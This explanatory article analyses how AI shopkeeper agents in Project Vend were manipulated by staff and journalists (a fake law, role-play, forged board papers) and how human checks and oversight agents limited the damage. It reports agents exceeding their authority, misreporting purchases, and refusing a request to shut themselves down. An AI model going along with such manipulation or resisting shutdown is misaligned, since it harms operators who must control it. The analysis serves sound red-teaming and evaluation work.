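Anthropic says the act specifically bans contracts of this kind, but the wording is narrower. The law as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024) covers contracts for future delivery made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade". The U.S. Code's *Commodity Exchanges* chapter defines a board of trade as "any organized exchange or other trading facility", which doesn't obviously include a Slack thread between an engineer and the AI shopkeeper. The employee may therefore have been wrong about this law, although other rules on futures and similar contracts might still have applied, and it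 was a bad deal in any case.

Anthropic doesn't mention either agent looking it up. If neither did, they gave up the contract as uncritically as they had embraced it, on a staff member's word. That turned out well here, but a customer could exploit the same weakness by inventing a law that entitles him to a refund.

The model may well have had information about the act already. Petersson, discussing attempts to manipulate the agents in general, told The Cognitive Revolution that a model will correctly answer a direct question about whether something is illegal, but will miss the problem when somebody tricks it into doing the thing. If he is right, an operator could give the terms of any unusual deal to a fresh copy of the model and ask directly whether the deal is legal, what the shop could lose and whether a vending business should be doing it. The fresh copy wouldn't have already praised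 the idea, as Seymour had by calling it "Brilliant!" Neither company has reported trying this on the onion contract.

Staff tried to buy gold bars below the market price. An employee might want one or two tungsten cubes for her desk, but she would want as many underpriced gold bars as the shop would sell, because gold is easy to resell. If she bought 20 bars at $100 below the market price, she could make $2,000 by reselling them.

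The 50% margin rule should have prevented any gold sales, because the shop would have had to charge twice what it paid for a bar, and nobody would buy gold at that price. If a customer is eager to accept a quote for gold, the quote is almost certainly too low. A person would also have had to approve buying the bars. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claudius agreed to any of these trades or who stopped them. An operator could avoid the problem by not letting the agent sell anything that customers can easily resell for cash.

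### Authority the agent did not have: a security guard and a sign-off

A member of Anthropic's education team told Claudius that several people had taken items from its fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment. But Claudius didn't know who they were and, according to Anthropic, had no way to trace them. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and started negotiating pay, offering $10 an hour.

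Claudius never established that there had been any thefts. A host of Latent Space remembers seeing a security camera at the machine in June 2025. If it was still there, Claudius could have asked Andon Labs to check the footage before trying to hire anyone.

At $10 an hour, a 40-hour week would have cost $400, a large expense for a small shop. At a 50% margin, the shop would have needed $800 in sales to cover it, about twice the $408.75 it took in on the day Seymour had praised.

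Seymour's approval rule should have prevented the offer, since hiring somebody is a financial decision. Claudius seems to have known the rule, but mentioned it only after another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ people and that $10 was well below California's minimum wage. It then backed down and said, "This would need CEO approval anyway…"

The rule failed because Claudius made an offer first and left approval for later. By then, an employee could reasonably have thought she had a job. An operator should require approval before the agent names a figure, at least for anything that isn't a sale. Even then, Seymour would have been the wrong one to ask, as neither company has said that Seymour had any more authority to hire people than Claudius did. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone was stealing, or whether the shop took any other action.

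Andon Labs has since let an agent called Luna hire two full-time workers at Andon Market, its store in San Francisco. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so Luna can't leave them with an illegal wage.

In the mildest case, staff convinced Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or phrase. This cost the shop nothing directly, and Anthropic doesn't say how long it lasted or who, if anyone, stopped it.

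It is still a real weakness, because one customer was able to change how Claudius wrote to everybody else. A sign-off like "ask me about 10% off" could do more harm. Even a harmless-looking addition can affect decisions, as the trust scores seem to have done at the Happy Hour. The firmer prompts of phase two dealt with discounts and probably didn't cover requests like this. A reasonable rule would let customers change their own orders, but let only the operator change instructions that apply to everyone.

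### The people who limited the damage

Other employees or the project's overseers stopped the onion contract, the job offer and the human CEO. Anthropic doesn't report that Seymour or any software intervened in these cases. The agents were also subject to several permanent human checks, which are countermeasures just as the CRM and the CEO agent are. Some of the examples below describe Andon Labs' machines in general and may not apply to Anthropic's.

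| Human check | What it stopped | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves purchases | The sale of MacBooks for $5 each | Cheap sales of goods already in stock, and promises that involve no purchase |
| A person reviews emails | A licensing proposal to MIT | Slack messages to customers |
| A person pays refunds | No reported case | Any refund that looks routine |
| Staff step in on Slack | The onion contract, the job offer and the human CEO | Anything that nobody notices in time |

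The check on purchases was the most important because it came just before the shop spent money. CBS News reports that people reviewed Claudius's purchase requests and stepped in when it got stuck. But they didn't try to stop every bad decision. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each with only about $1,600. It got an error message because the order exceeded its balance, so it bought three instead and was left with about $100.

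Emails are risky because they reach people who don't know about the experiment. In phase one, Andon Labs' staff received Claudius's messages to wholesalers, which Lewis-Kraus describes as a precaution. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked where to put a human reviewer if there could be only one or two, Axel Backlund chose email first.

Andon Labs paid refunds by hand, so its staff could have refused bad ones, but neither company reports that they did. Refunds tripled after Seymour arrived, so paying by hand may have delayed refunds more than it limited them.

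Help from colleagues on Slack was the least dependable of these checks. It worked because other employees could read the conversations and one of them happened to know about an obscure law from 1958. An operator whose customers talk to the agent privately would not get this help.

In August 2025, Andon Labs' network was small enough for its staff to monitor almost every customer interaction, according to its safety report. They couldn't read all of the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other, so Andon Labs used other models, which it calls oversight agents, to look for clear misbehavior and report it in real time. To save money, it showed each oversight agent only a short stretch of messages, and it overlapped the stretches so that an important exchange wouldn't be split between two agents. It also occasionally gave a reasoning model much longer pieces of the history to search.

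Andon Labs says the main weakness of the oversight agents was that they often lacked the context to tell whether an agent was telling the truth. For the same reason, they would probably have struggled with most of the exploits here. A few messages about onion prices look like good customer service, and a claim that a department has voted for "Big Dawg" looks fine to a model that can't check it.

Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs had also begun testing stronger controls, such as having a trusted model edit an agent's replies before anyone saw them, or blocking some replies. He didn't say which machines used them. Since Anthropic added no new guardrails in phase two, these controls probably played little part in its shop.

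### Why the agents look more robust than they were

As far as anyone has reported, the onion contract, the job offer and the $5 MacBooks cost the shop nothing, because people stopped them in time. Judging the agents by the shop's profits would therefore miss all three, even though the agents had agreed to the deals or offered them.

An operator should count the bad deals an agent agrees to separately from the ones that lose money, and use the first count to decide whether the agent needs less supervision. If an agent agrees to 20 bad deals in a month and people stop 18 of them, only two lose money. If the operator then removed the human checks because losses were low, all 20 such deals would go through.

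The profit figures may also leave out part of the cost of this help, since neither company says whether they include the hours people spent reviewing purchases, reading messages and undoing an election. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", some of it to get them out of situations like these. In August 2025, Andon Labs reported a lack of meaningful profits "despite regular intervention" from its team.

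Descriptions of the project don't always make this clear. Lichtenberg writes that the premise of the original machine was to let an agent run a business "with no human input". In the same article, Petersson says that, a year later, he doesn't think humans could do much better. That may be true of the newer agents. Andon Labs has also relaxed at least one check, since Claudius and Seymour could buy from Amazon themselves by 2026. In 2025, Backlund had expected to set a spending limit at this stage and "just see what happens". But neither company has said what limit it chose, or how often people still had to step in at Anthropic's shop.

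During the *Fortune* test, a staff member asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. This may have been the right answer to a customer, but an operator needs to be able to stop the agent without having to persuade it in a chat.

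## Journalists test the old and new setups

By late 2025, Anthropic's staff had spent months trying to trick Claudius and were starting to lose interest. Anthropic wanted new people to try it in a place the company didn't control, so it let Wall Street Journal reporters test the phase one setup and then the phase two setup. This is the closest either company has come to directly comparing the two setups.

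Joanna Stern, who hosted and stocked the machine, describes the trial in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The trial began in mid-November and lasted three weeks. Claudius started with $1,000, and its customers were nearly 70 journalists on Slack.

| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agents | Claudius alone | Claudius, with Seymour Cash as CEO |
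| Time in use | About one week | About two weeks |
| Purchases | Stern had to approve them | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 by itself |
| Last trick before everything became free | A made-up company rule | Forged board papers |
| Reported loss | More than $1,000 | No separate figure |

The new setup had a weaker check on purchases than the old one or the one in Anthropic's own offices, where Claudius still couldn't pay for anything without a human in phase two. In the newsroom, Claudius could have spent $960 of a $1,000 balance on twelve $80 orders without anyone's approval.

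### The old setup

Claudius was strict while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, and refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". It became easier to persuade once the rest of the journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour giveaway of everything in stock. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. Around the same time, it bought a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

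Stern's approval didn't prevent these purchases, presumably because she wanted to see what Claudius would do rather than protect its money. The newsroom later returned the PlayStation, which may be why the article's headline puts the loss at only "hundreds of dollars".

### The forged board papers

Seymour first ended the giveaway. "I've stopped the free promotion," it wrote to Claudius in a private chat that Stern could read. For a while, Claudius rejected requests for lower prices and special orders.

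Long then came back with two documents. One was a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. The other contained notes from a board meeting that never happened, which listed people from the Slack channel as board members. In the notes, the board suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales.

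Claudius told Seymour that the notes appeared to be fabricated, in what looked like an attempt to usurp the CEO's authority. Seymour replied that Claudius should ignore the notes until Long got one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting on record. This was a sensible response, and much better than how Claudius had handled Barry's fake rule. But the two agents kept discussing it, and Seymour eventually accepted the board's decision, which made everything free again.

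The Wall Street Journal doesn't say what changed Seymour's mind, or whether any of the four colleagues vouched for the meeting. Their word wouldn't have proved much, because two of the names were Rob and Joanna. These were presumably Rob Barry, who had already talked Claudius into charging nothing, and Joanna Stern, who was writing the story.

Seymour also requested confirmation from an "actual board member", and may have taken its list of board members from Long's notes. If so, it had already accepted that the board existed when it questioned whether the board had met.

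### Why the approval rule failed

Seymour's approval rule was meant for requests like discounts. Long tried to take away Seymour's power to refuse such requests rather than ask for a discount, and the published rule doesn't cover who can remove that power.

The rule then broke down step by step:

1. Claudius brought Long's claim to Seymour, as a careful employee would.
2. Seymour had to judge whether it was still in charge, apparently with nothing to go on but documents and messages from the people trying to fool it.
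3. Once Seymour accepted the board as its superior, the suspension of for-profit sales became an order.
4. Claudius had no one else to ask, because the agent that approved its decisions had agreed.

A more disciplined CEO might not have done better, because it would also have obeyed its board. Making Seymour stricter about discounts helps only while Seymour believes it has the authority to refuse them.

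Customers also gain much more from this kind of lie than from haggling. Suppose 100 customers each ask for a free snack that costs the shop $2, and Seymour wrongly approves 10% of the requests. The shop loses $20. If one customer instead convinces Seymour that the board has suspended sales, all 100 get a snack and the shop loses $200.

The vote at Anthropic that briefly made an employee CEO exposed the same weakness, because the agents again let customers decide in a chat who was in charge. An operator can fix this by using ordinary software to check which account is giving an order, and by allowing only its own account to suspend the CEO or set prices to zero. The kiosk would then have kept charging for the chips even if Seymour had believed everything in Long's notes.

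### Was the context window too full?

Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius's behavior might have deteriorated because its context window filled up. A model can more easily stray from its goals and limits as instructions, conversations and history accumulate. Logan Graham of Anthropic added that this model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude.

Both setups were strict at first and gave in later, which fits the context-window explanation. But that timing would also fit if the journalists were getting better at persuasion.

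The explanation is also ambiguous. Seymour's instructions might still have been in the context window but surrounded by too much other text, or some important messages, such as Seymour's own demand for confirmation, might have dropped out of it. An operator could deal with the second problem by pinning open questions to the top of the context, but that might not help with the first.

The context window may not even have been full. At a generous 200 tokens per message, Long's 140 messages in the first week would total 28,000 tokens. That would nearly fill the 30,000-token window used in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the simulation that Project Vend grew out of. But the models themselves could take at least 100,000 tokens, and neither company has said what limit applied in the newsroom.

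Backlund and Petersson also tested whether full windows explained the breakdowns in their simulation. For each of nine models, they compared the average day when the window filled up and the average day when the model stopped selling. The correlation between the two was only 0.167, so they concluded that growing inputs couldn't be the whole explanation.

That figure depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its window would have filled on day 111. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. Even that correlation doesn't show that full windows caused the failures, because a model that does more each day fills its window sooner and may also make its first serious mistake sooner.

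Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window filled, so a full window didn't cause an immediate collapse. But GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory when the researchers gave it windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The founders later gave Latent Space a more clear-cut account, in which full windows broke the models. The models in the paper were also older and mostly failed by misjudging when deliveries would arrive, which is a different problem from giving in to a forger.

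A direct test would show Long's papers to fresh copies of Seymour, perhaps 50 times under each of these conditions, and let the discussion with Claudius continue as it did in the newsroom:

| What is in the context beforehand | What it would mean if Seymour often gave in |
|---|---|
| Seymour's instructions only | The papers can work without a long history |
| The instructions and a long run of routine sales messages | If it gave in more often than with the instructions alone, length does harm by itself |
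| The instructions and an equally long run of real messages from the newsroom | If it gave in more often than with the routine messages, what people wrote matters as well as how much they wrote |

The routine messages are the important part of this design. Clearing the context removes both the clutter and the earlier persuasion, so an operator who saw an improvement afterward couldn't tell which of the two had caused the problem.

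Anthropic could test Graham's point about guardrails by repeating the experiment with the public version of the same model. Fewer guardrails might help explain why Claudius offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes for the newsroom, although it had refused to sell cigarettes at the start. They seem less likely to explain the free snacks, because a safety guardrail probably wouldn't block something as harmless as giving away a bag of chips. Neither company has reported running either test.

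### How fair the comparison was

The journalists had more practice by the time they tested the new setup. Long had already learned what worked on Claudius over 140 messages, and everyone in the channel knew that the machine could be talked into charging nothing. The new setup might have lasted longer if the newsroom had tried it first.

It also had to resist tricks for about twice as long. If a shop has a 10% chance each day of falling for a trick like this, it has a 52% chance of doing so within a week and a 77% chance within two. The Wall Street Journal doesn't report which day either version was tricked, so we can't compare how long they resisted.

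Even a clear improvement would have been hard to explain, because the model, the CEO and the purchase limit all changed together. Each setup also had only one run, so the result may have depended on what one determined reporter tried.

The missing loss figure also matters because both versions ended with everything free, which can lead to very different losses. If the machine held goods that cost $150, the shop could lose at most $150 before restocking, but it could lose its whole balance if Claudius kept placing $80 orders and giving those away too. Graham said that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress, but the article gives no figures to support this.

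I think the new setup was probably somewhat harder to exploit. Its agents recognized the forgery, while the old Claudius had missed a cruder lie. But that helps little if the agents can later talk themselves out of their conclusion.

### The *Fortune* test

When about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested the Andon Labs agent Vendo in June 2026, it rejected a forged hotel letter. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo also had the real job of buying essential items for the people attending a conference.

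The agent was much worse at handling dozens of requests at once than at spotting the letter. It lost track of several orders and noted that it had bought items when it hadn't. It "panic-ordered everything the night before the conference", and the goods barely arrived in time. Lukas Petersson said that the agent is really good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred requests in parallel.

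In a shop, an agent that trusted false notes like these would refuse a refund to an honest customer whose order never existed.

The rejected letter doesn't show that Andon Labs had fixed the weakness Long exploited, because Vendo was a different agent with a different job. Lichtenberg doesn't say which model Vendo used or whether it had a CEO. It was buying supplies for an event, so it may not have had any prices that somebody could persuade it to set to zero.

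The forgeries also had different aims. Long's papers took away the power of the agent that could say no, whereas the hotel letter sought approval for a request. Petersson said after the rejection that he was relieved it wasn't so easy to get illegal goods from AIs, which supports the suspicion that Vendo objected to the goods and not to the forgery. Free snacks are legal, so to refuse them an agent has to notice the lie or object to losing the money.

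Seymour and Claudius also rejected Long's papers at first and gave in only after further discussion. Nothing in Lichtenberg's account suggests that the *Fortune* editor kept pressing Vendo after the first refusal, so Vendo's answer is comparable to Seymour's first reply, before the coup succeeded.

One refusal would be weak evidence even if everything else had been the same, because an agent that accepts half of all forged letters will reject the first one half the time. To be 95% confident that an agent accepts fewer than 10% of forged letters, an operator would need to see it reject 29 in a row in independent trials. Trials of the newsroom exploit should use board papers like Long's, the current Claudius and Seymour, and an attacker who keeps arguing after the first refusal.

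## Working out which change caused the improvement

The newsroom trial couldn't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new CEO, because both were introduced together. The results from Anthropic's own offices have the same problem over a longer period. The shop started making money in late 2025, but its profit depended on much more than how often customers talked Claudius into a bad deal.

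### What the profit charts show

Anthropic published two charts of the business over time. The four markers explained in the first chart's caption are the CRM, a second machine in San Francisco, and the openings in New York and London. The second chart combines the profits from all locations, and according to its caption, weeks with a negative profit margin "were largely eliminated" as phase two went on.

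The Decoder describes the second chart as a row of weekly bars from March to December 2025, with sharp losses in April and May and only gains from October. Anthropic published the chart on December 18, so the unbroken run of profits lasted about 11 weeks at most. Neither account gives a dollar figure for any week in its text.

The October date suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may have helped, because Anthropic had released it at the end of September. But Anthropic doesn't say when Claudius switched to it, and the caption lists no marker for the model upgrades, the cost check, the payment links or Seymour. Anthropic also doesn't say when Andon Labs bought the laser etching machine, which made some of the tungsten cubes profitable but didn't improve anyone's ability to refuse customers.

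Combining the locations in one chart can hide losses at one of them. Suppose the San Francisco machines lose $100 a week because of haggling, while New York and London each earn $80. The chart would show a profit of $60, even if haggling in San Francisco were costing Claudius as much as before.

It isn't clear which costs Anthropic subtracted, either. Running the agents can be a large expense for a small shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found that revenue at Andon Market was "lagging far behind the AI token cost to operate". If the company left out token costs, the office shop may have earned less than Anthropic's chart suggests, especially while Seymour and Claudius were talking all night.

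### Later claims about profitability

At the end of August 2025, Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. This is consistent with Anthropic's chart, since the steady profits began about a month later and the statement covered machines at several companies. It suggests that the turnaround was recent when Anthropic wrote about it in December.

Lukas Petersson was much more positive by June 2026. He told Lichtenberg that six months after the machine's installation "it was doing so well that it started to become a bit boring". After a year, he didn't think humans could do much better. The article gives no sales, costs or profits, and neither company has published accounts for the office shop since December 2025. A host of Latent Space said the shop was now profitable, but the founders gave no figures.

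It is easy enough to believe that the shop makes money. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025, which fits Anthropic's chart.

The comparison with humans needs better evidence, because nobody has reported a person running the same shop for the same customers. According to technews, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline in the Vending-Bench simulation in May 2025. But three months later, Andon Labs' agents, running on various models in real offices, still weren't making meaningful money.

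Andon Labs' later businesses have struggled too. Andon Market opened in April 2026 with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September, Slashdot reports. The company's café in Stockholm was also losing money. Both businesses have to pay rent and wages, unlike the office shop, so neither their losses nor the shop's profits show how gullible the agents are.

### Why profit is a poor measure of resistance

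A shop can become profitable while its agent concedes just as much as before. Suppose that in one month a shop earns $300 before concessions, and customers make 80 requests and get $400 in concessions, so the shop loses $100. Later, it starts selling T-shirts and opens a second machine, which together earn another $500 a month. If customers still make 80 requests and get $400 in concessions, the shop now makes a profit of $400, even though each request still costs it an average of $5.

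A business can also lose money without anyone exploiting it. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. All 15 businesses on the benchmark's page had lost money, and ten had made no sales. Giltpost, for example, had lost $303 without making a sale, so its loss can't have come from discounts to customers.

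### Other explanations for the improvement

Anthropic kept changing the setup throughout phase two, so several changes could have contributed to any good month. The order of the changes also matters, because an operator who sees only one sequence could easily give most of the credit to whichever change came first. Suppose each request costs a shop $10 on average under its old setup. A cost check alone would reduce this to $4, a newer model alone to $5, and both together to $3. If the operator adds the check first, it seems to save $6 and the model only $1. If the model comes first, it seems to save $5 and the check only $2.

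Discounts may also have fallen partly because staff grew bored with haggling and stopped asking, and Anthropic itself says this helped. The new offices probably had the opposite effect, since staff in New York and London had a new machine to try out.

An operator opening a shop shouldn't expect customers to be tired of haggling already. In *What happens when AI runs a store*, a spring 2026 article in the newsletter Sources, a clerk at Andon Market says customers most consistently try to barter with Luna, the AI manager, and ask for discounts. A setup that seems to resist haggling after six months at Anthropic might do much worse in its first week somewhere else.

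The product mix affects the dollar size of each concession. A 25% discount costs the shop $1 on a $4 drink and $20 on an $80 metal cube. If customers go back from cubes to drinks, the average discount in dollars falls sharply even if the agent still gives the same percentage off. Custom merchandise can also raise profits without any change in how the agent handles hagglers.

Some improvement was likely even without the changes. Anthropic and Andon Labs started making them right after the first months, which were unusually bad and included losses on metal cubes, and unusually bad periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

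People kept other losses out of the accounts, as when an employee stopped the onion contract. The best-known figures, such as the 80% fall in discounts after Seymour arrived, lack starting counts or dollar values.

Neither company has published newer figures on concessions at the office shop, though they could probably do so easily. Slashdot reports that monitors inside Andon Market show all its sales to the dollar, and according to Сизов, Andon Labs already compares models in its simulation by the refunds they pay.

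### Measuring the cost per request

A better measure starts with the number of times customers tried to get something. A request here means any conversation in which a customer asks for a lower price, or for money, goods or credit. The cost of a concession is the difference between what the shop should have received under its own rules and what the agent agreed to accept. Then

cost per request = total cost of concessions / number of requests,

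which is the same as

share of requests granted × average cost of a granted request.

A refused request counts as no loss, but it still counts toward the number of requests. A refund that the shop owes also counts as no loss, because the rules require it. A bad deal that a person stops should count at its full cost, since the agent agreed to it.

This measure doesn't count concessions nobody asked for, such as a below-cost quote or a storewide sale. The operator should track those separately, for example as the average loss per quote.

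A hypothetical shop shows why the number of requests matters so much:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a discount | 100 | 40 |
| Discounts granted | 50 | 10 |
| Share granted | 50% | 25% |
| Average discount | $5 | $5 |
| Total cost | $250 | $50 |
| Cost per request | $2.50 | $1.25 |

The number of discounts fell by 80%, but the share of requests the agent granted fell by only 50%. The rest of the drop came from the 60% fall in requests (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If new customers brought requests back up to 100, the shop would grant 25 discounts, not 10.

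Even the halved rate could be misleading. If the remaining hagglers went after expensive items and the average discount rose to $10, the ten discounts would cost $100, or $2.50 per request, the same as before the change.

The 80% drop Anthropic reported is consistent with any split of this kind. If requests had also fallen by 80%, Claudius would have been just as lenient as before.

### Replaying old requests

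Dividing by the number of requests doesn't fully solve the problem, because the requests themselves change. The people who still haggle after six months may be the most skilled, which would make a better agent look worse. An operator can avoid this by giving the same requests to different setups:

1. Choose a few hundred requests at random from the logs, including honest ones and ones the agent refused.
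2. Restore what the agent had in front of it at the time: the earlier messages, stock, costs and customer records.
3. Disconnect the tools from the outside world, so that the agent can't send real emails or buy anything.
4. Run every request several times on each setup.
5. Have people score the replies without knowing which setup produced them.

The setups should differ in one component at a time. Testing every combination of five components, such as the model, the cost check, the CRM, the CEO and the firmer prompt, would take 32 setups. Testing the full setup and then removing each component in turn would take only six.

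Removing components one at a time can undervalue those that do similar work. In the earlier example, the cost check and the newer model together save $7 per request. But removing the check raises the cost by only $2, and removing the model raises it by only $1, because the remaining one still provides much of the saving. The operator should also test each component alone on the old setup. This brings the total to 12 setups, still far fewer than 32.

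Andon Labs' simulation applies the same principle to the model. The founders told Latent Space that they give every model the same simple set of tools and prompts to avoid favoring any, although they might accidentally have picked a set that suits some models better. An operator replaying requests has the same problem, since a prompt written for Sonnet 4 may not be the best one for its successor.

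The simulation also shows why one run isn't enough. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs averages five runs per model and reports a margin for each result. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, plus or minus $2,094, and Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937, plus or minus $1,181. The $245 difference is much too small to show which is the better shopkeeper.

A replay's main weakness is that the customer can't respond to anything new. If the old agent granted a discount in its third message, the customer's next message may be a thank-you, which makes no sense if the new agent refused. The safest approach is to stop the replay at the agent's first decision and score only that reply. This works for a simple request or a false claim about an earlier promise, but not for a customer who wears the agent down over many messages. To test that, the operator needs live attackers who can adapt to each setup.

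The operator should also hold back some requests for testing and not look at them while improving the prompts. An agent whose prompt warns it about influencers will probably do well on the old influencer requests, but that is little evidence of how it will handle the next trick.

### Trying changes on live customers

A live trial can reveal new tricks that a replay misses. The operator assigns conversations at random to the old or new setup and compares the cost per request. Because both setups run during the same weeks, customer fatigue and the product mix should affect them about equally.

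If each conversation is randomly assigned to a version of the shopkeeper, a customer who gets a refusal can open another thread and hope for the other version. It is better to assign each customer to one version for the whole trial. The two versions also shouldn't share memories of their conversations.

Fairness limits what the operator can test this way. Colleagues talk to each other, and someone who pays $20 for an item that a coworker got for $15 has reason to complain. The operator should keep listed prices and the rules for valid refunds the same in both groups, and vary only what the agent has to do before granting an exception, such as filling in a form. The operator could also tell customers about the trial in advance and repay anyone who ended up worse off.

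A small shop may not have enough customers for this. The operator needs about 55 independent requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 25% in the share of requests granted, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430 per group. If a few people make most of the requests, the operator needs more, because one person's attempts tend to be similar.

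An operator with several locations can also introduce a change in one city a few weeks before the others. If New York gets the CRM in the first month and London in the second, and each city sees a drop after getting it, the drops are hard to attribute to a change that reached every office at once, such as a new model. Three offices are too few to be sure, but staggering the change adds little work if the operator already planned to make it everywhere.
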